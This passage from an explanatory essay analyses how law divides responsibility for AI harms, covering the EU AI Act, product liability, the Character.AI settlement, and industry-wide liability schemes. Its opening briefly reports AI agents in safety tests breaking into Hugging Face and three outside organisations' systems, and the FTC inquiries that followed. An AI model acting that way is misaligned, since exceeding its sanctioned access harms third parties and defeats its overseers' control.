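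Government authorities can compel answers. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. On 14 October, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it has made similar demands of people at other AI companies. Infobae stresses that an investigation is not an accusation. By early November, the FTC had announced no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI. Eight states have sued OpenAI, but those suits concern harm to minors who use ChatGPT.

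Ferguson thinks developers should be liable when they instruct agents in tests that lead to hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. This gives the victim one obvious party to approach, but on its own it understates the role of a firm like Irregular, which controlled the connection that Anthropic thought was closed.

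The executives' testimony could show who knew about the warnings and had the power to act on them, which is the largest gap in the evidence. But in an inquiry into consumer harm, the FTC may not pursue that question on behalf of Hugging Face or the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered, since they were outside the tests and were not customers misled about a product. The FTC may also have good reason to ask METR what it saw as an investigator, but if groups that help examine accidents regularly face legal inquiries, others may be slower to volunteer.

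## How the law divides duties among several parties

Before an accident happens, the law tries to settle who has to take precautions and who will have to pay, often among parties that have never dealt with one another. Lawmakers seldom say which moral principle guides them, but each of their rules fits some principles better than others.

### Duties by role

The European Union's AI Act gives each party duties according to its role. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, distinguish three main roles:

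| Role | Who has it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A company that develops a general-purpose model | Inform the companies that build on the model and, if it is among the most capable, assess and reduce the risks it poses to society |
| System provider | A company that supplies an AI application | Manage the risks of a high-risk application and make it accurate and robust |
| Deployer | A person or organisation that uses the application in its work | Follow the instructions and supervise a high-risk application |

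An application is high-risk if, for example, it helps decide who gets a place at a university. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk applications to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on their type.

This division makes sense if duties should go to whoever knows about a risk and can reduce it. A model provider can make its model less likely to reveal private data, which protects the customers of every company that builds on it. A university knows better than the provider how its staff use the application. Neither has to do the other's job, so the Act mostly avoids duties that several parties could only fulfil together.

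Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, doubt that knowledge and control divide so clearly among the parties. Developers often keep a model's weaknesses confidential or don't know about them, and some risks appear only when products from different companies interact. A bank that uses an AI agent may therefore have to manage risks that nobody has told it about. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible to its regulator, but also give its suppliers duties in line with their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

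Some duties in the EU AI Act arise only after someone has failed in another duty. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) gives the example of the bodies that certify high-risk applications. If one of these bodies no longer meets its requirements, the authority that appointed it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the appointment. The authority is a fallback duty-bearer, but it can only prevent further bad certificates and does not compensate anyone.

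Lawniczak also notes that some duties depend on what a provider believes. For example, a provider must correct or withdraw a high-risk application if it has reason to think the application breaks the rules. Collins, by contrast, judges duties by the facts.

### When a system changes hands

Suppose a company buys a general-purpose assistant and turns it into a tool for ranking university applicants. Under Article 25 of the Act, the buyer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the seller stops being its provider. Under amendments adopted by the European Parliament and Council (2026), the seller must still cooperate by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the buyer access for testing. The seller does not have these duties if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

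The seller's terms can thus limit its responsibility, much as a product's instructions do on Matthias's account. The exception is fair to a seller that never agreed to the new use, but less fair to the applicants, who are not parties to the contract and may be ranked by a buyer that does not understand the system's weaknesses. Goodin's principle would still require the seller to warn of any serious fault it knows about, because the applicants depend on that warning and giving it takes little effort.

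The same amendments divide one prohibition between suppliers and users. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), one of two new bans that apply from 2 December 2026 covers AI-generated intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented. A supplier breaks the ban by offering a system for making such images. It also does so if its system lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly make the images without much technical work. A user breaks the ban only by using the system to make them. The supplier therefore has to guard against a probable kind of misuse, much as Thompson's executive should foresee probable kinds of mistake.

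### Who falls outside the roles

AI agents use tools, such as web browsers and programs that run code. The makers of these tools are often neither model providers nor system providers, and Gardhouse and colleagues consider this perhaps the hardest many-hands problem that agents create. The Act relies mainly on contracts. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing what information and technical help the suppliers will give. Suppliers that release a tool publicly under a free, open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

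The exemption protects volunteers who publish software and may never learn who uses it. But if thousands of agents rely on a free tool with a dangerous flaw, its maker may be the only one who can repair it quickly. The maker could then have a moral duty to do so, based on capacity, even though the Act assigns none. However, a volunteer who cannot afford the work might reasonably ask the companies that profit from the tool to pay for it.

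Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that the Act gives injured people no right of their own to sue, though they may be able to use other laws. Enforcement depends almost entirely on public authorities, including the EU's AI Office, which had about 125 employees in late 2025. So the applicants may benefit from a provider's duty without having a legal right to make the provider perform it.

### Paying for a defective product

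Compensation depends on other laws. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, reports that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, which left much of the subject to national law. The EU does have a new Product Liability Directive for defective products, which member states must first write into their own law. It is due to apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that on 4 December the Irish government still expected to meet the deadline but had not published a draft.

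Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that new rules treat software as a product, even if customers use it over the internet, and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. A manufacturer could previously argue that a defect arose only after the sale, but it can no longer do so if the defect comes from its own update or from the lack of a necessary safety update.

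This kind of liability fits David Miller's category of responsibility for an outcome without blame. The fit is imperfect because most national laws let a company defend itself by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

The Directive also sets out whom an injured person can sue, starting with the manufacturer of the product or of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can sue the importer, the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, the firm that stores and ships the product. A shop, and sometimes an online platform, becomes liable if it does not name a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier within a month. Mondaq's *Who’s Liable Now* says the aim is to ensure that consumers can always find at least one accountable party.

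That comes close to meeting O'Neill's demand for a definite duty-bearer. The rule for shops is especially well designed, because a shop can avoid paying by giving a name that it probably knows and the customer probably does not.

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and it does not cover damage to property or data that they use professionally. The organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 therefore could not have relied on it even if it had already applied.

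### One victim and several debtors

If several companies are liable under the Directive for the same damage, they can be jointly and severally liable, which means the injured person may recover her whole loss from any one of them. That company can then ask the others for their shares under national law.

In the example of the icy path, the fair shares of the woman's £40,000 loss were £24,000 for the bankrupt building-services firm, £12,000 for the landlord and £4,000 for the developer. If each owed only its own share, she would receive £16,000. Now suppose that a court holds all three jointly and severally liable. (The landlord made no product, so his liability would have to come from national law.) The result depends on whom she sues:

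| She sues | It pays her | It recovers | Its final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | £40,000 | £12,000 from the landlord | £28,000 |
| The landlord | £40,000 | £4,000 from the developer | £36,000 |

The victim receives full compensation from whichever party she sues, provided that party has the money. Suing the developer has the same outcome as making the developer the fallback, but suing the landlord may ruin him. Joint and several liability protects the victim well, but by itself it lets her choose who bears the bankrupt firm's share. Some legal systems avoid this by dividing that share among the parties that can still pay.

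The rule combines two competing views of individual responsibility. Each party is liable to the woman for the whole harm, much as Ludwig holds each of the ten attackers fully responsible for the death. She should not have to work out how a model, an assistant and an instruction combined to leave ice on a path. Among themselves, the parties pay in proportion, as Narveson would recommend. The law can use both views because it separates what the victim may claim from how the parties divide the payment.

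### The company behind the chatbot

American courts have had to apply older law to AI. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, alleging that a chatbot had driven him to it. She also sued the company's two founders and Google. The founders had worked on chatbot technology at Google before they started the company, and Google later rehired them (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

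Although Google did not run the service, it remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks (Hilbert, 2026, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*). This ground is narrower than causation and closer to what the UN Guiding Principles call contributing to a harm.

Hilbert generalises from such cases by dividing the making and use of an AI system into five layers: choosing what the system should optimise, training it, offering it to particular customers, giving it instructions, and watching for harm afterwards. People make deliberate choices at each layer, and their responsibility depends on how specific their intentions were and what they should have foreseen. A company that trains a chatbot shapes the range of sentences it can produce but does not choose each one, much as the maker of a die chooses its faces but not which one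 comes up.

The same reasoning covers the maker of Matthias's lift. Hilbert's account explains why both Google and Character Technologies might owe something, but it is less helpful for deciding how much each owes, because there is no common scale for comparing one company's early research with the other's decision to offer the service to teenagers. Hilbert lists the division of shares among many suppliers as a gap. One model he suggests is the American Superfund law on polluted land, under which a contributor has to prove that it owes less.

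The parties in the Garcia case agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case did not fill that gap. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the agreement covers Character.AI, its founders and Google, and that they also settled four other cases. The filings did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case.

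A settlement can spare a family years of litigation, and the defendants can divide the payment however they like. But no court decided whether Google owed anything, so the next company that supplies technology to a risky start-up does not know what its legal duties are.

### Making an industry pay for one company

Some accidents could cost more than any single company owns. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A company that could pay only a small part of such a loss has little financial reason to prevent the rest. Friedman proposes that the other frontier companies cover whatever the company at fault cannot pay. American insurers already do something similar through state guaranty funds, which cover claims when an insurer becomes insolvent.

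Suppose an accident causes a loss of 100, and the company at fault can pay 30. The other three divide the remaining 70 according to how risky each of them is:

| Company | Share of the remaining 70 | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| A, which caused the accident | None | 30 |
| B | 50% | 35 |
| C | 30% | 21 |
| D | 20% | 14 |

The prospect of these payments would give B, C and D a reason to care how A behaves. Suppose A has a 1% chance of causing this accident in any year, and a safety tool costing 0.4 a year would halve that chance. The tool would prevent an average loss of 0.5 a year. Under ordinary liability, A would save only 0.15 a year by using it, because A never pays more than 30, and the others would save nothing. Under Friedman's scheme, the others would save 0.35 between them, so the four companies would gain by buying the tool together. None would save enough to buy it alone, so they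 would still need an agreement.

How much each party pays depends on how the law measures risk. Friedman suggests a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. If D halved its risk score from 20 to 10 while the others stayed at 50 and 30, it would pay about 7.8 instead of 14. But computing power and revenue mostly measure size, so if the formula used nothing else, D could lower its payment by shrinking but not by testing its models better.

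A company might also take more risks if its rivals will pay for its accidents. Friedman's main answer is to make the others pay only after the company at fault has run out of money. He acknowledges that this could bankrupt a company that was close to an important advance in safety, or let a less careful competitor buy what is left of it. The others could instead pay earlier, perhaps as a loan that the company at fault must repay.

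### Is it fair to charge the careful companies?

B, C and D pay more than twice as much as A, even though they may have done nothing wrong. Friedman defends the scheme mainly by pointing to its effects on safety, which does not fully answer the objection that only the guilty should pay.

A partial reply is that someone innocent will pay either way. Without the scheme, the victims bear the 70, though they neither profited from frontier AI nor had any influence over A. Paying also doesn't mean accepting blame. If the payments are loans and A survives, A still owes the whole loss.

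If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is right, B, C and D may, simply by competing, have helped create the pressure under which A cut corners. This is a reason to charge them something, though not necessarily 35, 21 and 14.

The reply is weakest where the other companies could not have known what A was doing. A law that charges companies for failing to restrain a rival should therefore let them inspect that rival or pay someone independent to do so. Friedman expects the companies to negotiate common safety practices and outside audits, and would include an antitrust exemption in the law to make this easier.

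Under the scheme, the law would give each company its own debt, which falls due if another company cannot pay, so the AI industry itself need not be a duty-bearer. Friedman thinks the companies might respond by founding a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. On Collins's account, that insurer could itself have duties. The state would still have to prepare for a loss that bankrupts the whole industry. The scheme also does nothing for victims until a court has found some company liable.

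### When nobody knows whose product it was

Friedman's scheme relies on being able to identify the company at fault. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered the claims of women who said that DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, had given them cancer. Some 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and decades later few of the daughters could find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. The court allowed a daughter to sue companies that had together sold a substantial share of the drug. Each had to pay in proportion to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother had taken.

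Under market-share liability, a company that sold 40% of a drug pays 40% of a plaintiff's loss, even though it may not have harmed her. Over hundreds of cases, the company will pay for roughly as much harm as it caused, so the rule is fairer than it looks in any one case.

The AI model involved in a harm can be equally hard to identify, for instance if an unknown attacker used one to write malicious software and left no record. But every company's DES was about equally dangerous, while AI models differ greatly in how readily they help an attacker. If courts divided such a loss by market share, a careful developer with many customers would pay more than a careless one with few. Shares based on how often each model complies with harmful requests would be fairer, provided that an independent party measured those rates.

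A compensation fund can pay victims without identifying a responsible party. Hilbert mentions the American vaccine fund, which gets its money from a tax on each dose, and the insurance pool that nuclear operators pay into. About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. Hilbert would use such funds to supplement liability for fault.

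Funds rely on the principle that those who benefit from an activity should help bear its costs. They can also pay victims quickly. But a flat tax would charge careful and careless developers alike, and a fund that does not investigate cannot tell victims what happened. A better fund would charge riskier companies more, pay victims first, and then investigate and recover the money from whoever was at fault.

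### States and the harm that others do

International law treats states as bearers of duties. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its articles on state responsibility (2001). A state is responsible when conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its international obligations.

International law always treats the conduct of government bodies as the state's own. If a test by the UK AI Security Institute damaged computers abroad, the test would count as Britain's act, although Britain could still deny that it had broken any obligation. A private company's conduct normally does not count as the state's, even if the state supports the company. In 1986, the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for every abuse by the Nicaraguan rebels it had financed, trained and armed, because it lacked effective control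 over the operations in question. By the same reasoning, a government that buys a developer's models does not become responsible for everything those models do.

A state can breach its own duty by letting others do harm. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. Duties to prevent harm are often duties of due diligence, which require a state to take reasonable steps but not to guarantee success.

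The law can use duties of due diligence to deal with outcomes that no party can bring about alone. In 2007, the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had broken its duty to try to prevent it. The court said that a state cannot excuse itself by showing that its own efforts would have been insufficient, partly because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. Each state therefore has a duty that it can fulfil, and the court did not need to assume that the states also had a duty as a group. Collins could accept this reasoning without changing her theory.

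### Harm from many states

The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2020), a proposal by André Nollkaemper and other legal scholars, covers cases in which several states break their obligations and contribute to a single, indivisible injury. Under the proposal, these states share responsibility, and each can owe reparation for the whole injury, whether each state's conduct was enough to cause it or only their combined conduct was. If two states broke a treaty by polluting a river as Jiang and Naumov's two factories do, both would be responsible under the proposal even if neither could have saved the fish alone, and neither could use the other's pollution as a defense.

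The International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to climate change in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. Nearly every state emits greenhouse gases, and no state causes global warming alone. The court nevertheless advised that each state must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, which can include regulating private companies. What a state must do depends partly on its capabilities. An injured state may hold any one state responsible for breaching its duty without proceeding against every other state in breach. To obtain compensation, it must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and its injury. The opinion is not binding, and the court did not say that any particular state had broken the law or how much any state should pay.

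Part of this carries over to AI. If states have a duty to prevent serious harm from AI companies under their control, a state cannot excuse itself because other states also have careless developers. The duty would be heavier for the United States and China than for a country that trains no frontier models. A small country harmed by an American developer's agents could ask whether the US government had taken reasonable steps to prevent such harm, without having to show that the government directed the agents.

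It is less certain whether international law already contains such a duty for AI. Treaties and judgments have long recognized a duty to prevent environmental damage across borders, and states have agreed for decades on scientific reports about the climate. States have no comparable agreement on what a careful state does about AI, so it would be harder to prove that one had fallen short. They also measure emissions in tonnes, but have no unit for how much each state's developers contribute to the danger of an AI race. The comparison therefore supports duties to regulate, warn and cooperate better than it supports a formula for dividing compensation. The climate opinion may not be needed for an ordinary break-in by one company's agents, because the victim can often trace the harm to one developer in one country.

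### What the law leaves open

Legislators can give duties to companies without deciding whether companies are moral agents. Velasquez could accept the whole Product Liability Directive as a useful way to compensate injured people, while Collins could say that it recognises duties manufacturers already had. Courts' success in treating companies as debtors does not show which of them is right.

Legal and moral duties can also begin and end at different times. Because the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, the provider of a tool for ranking university applicants does not yet have to meet them, but applicants have the same reason to want a reliable tool now as they will have in 2028. Claims under the Product Liability Directive generally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A company that discovers in the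 eleventh year that its software destroyed someone's family photographs may owe the owner nothing in court, even though its product caused the loss.

A law may also assign a duty to the wrong party. If developers persuaded a legislature to make users responsible for faults that only developers can find, users would have a legal duty they could not properly fulfil. The developers could still find the faults, and would have a further reason to do so because they had helped leave everyone else unprotected.

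Finally, a victim may want more than compensation. In Friedman's scheme, B, C and D could pay their 70 in full without owing an apology, because they did not cause the accident. The victims could still ask A what went wrong and whether anyone had warned it, but the scheme does not require A to answer.
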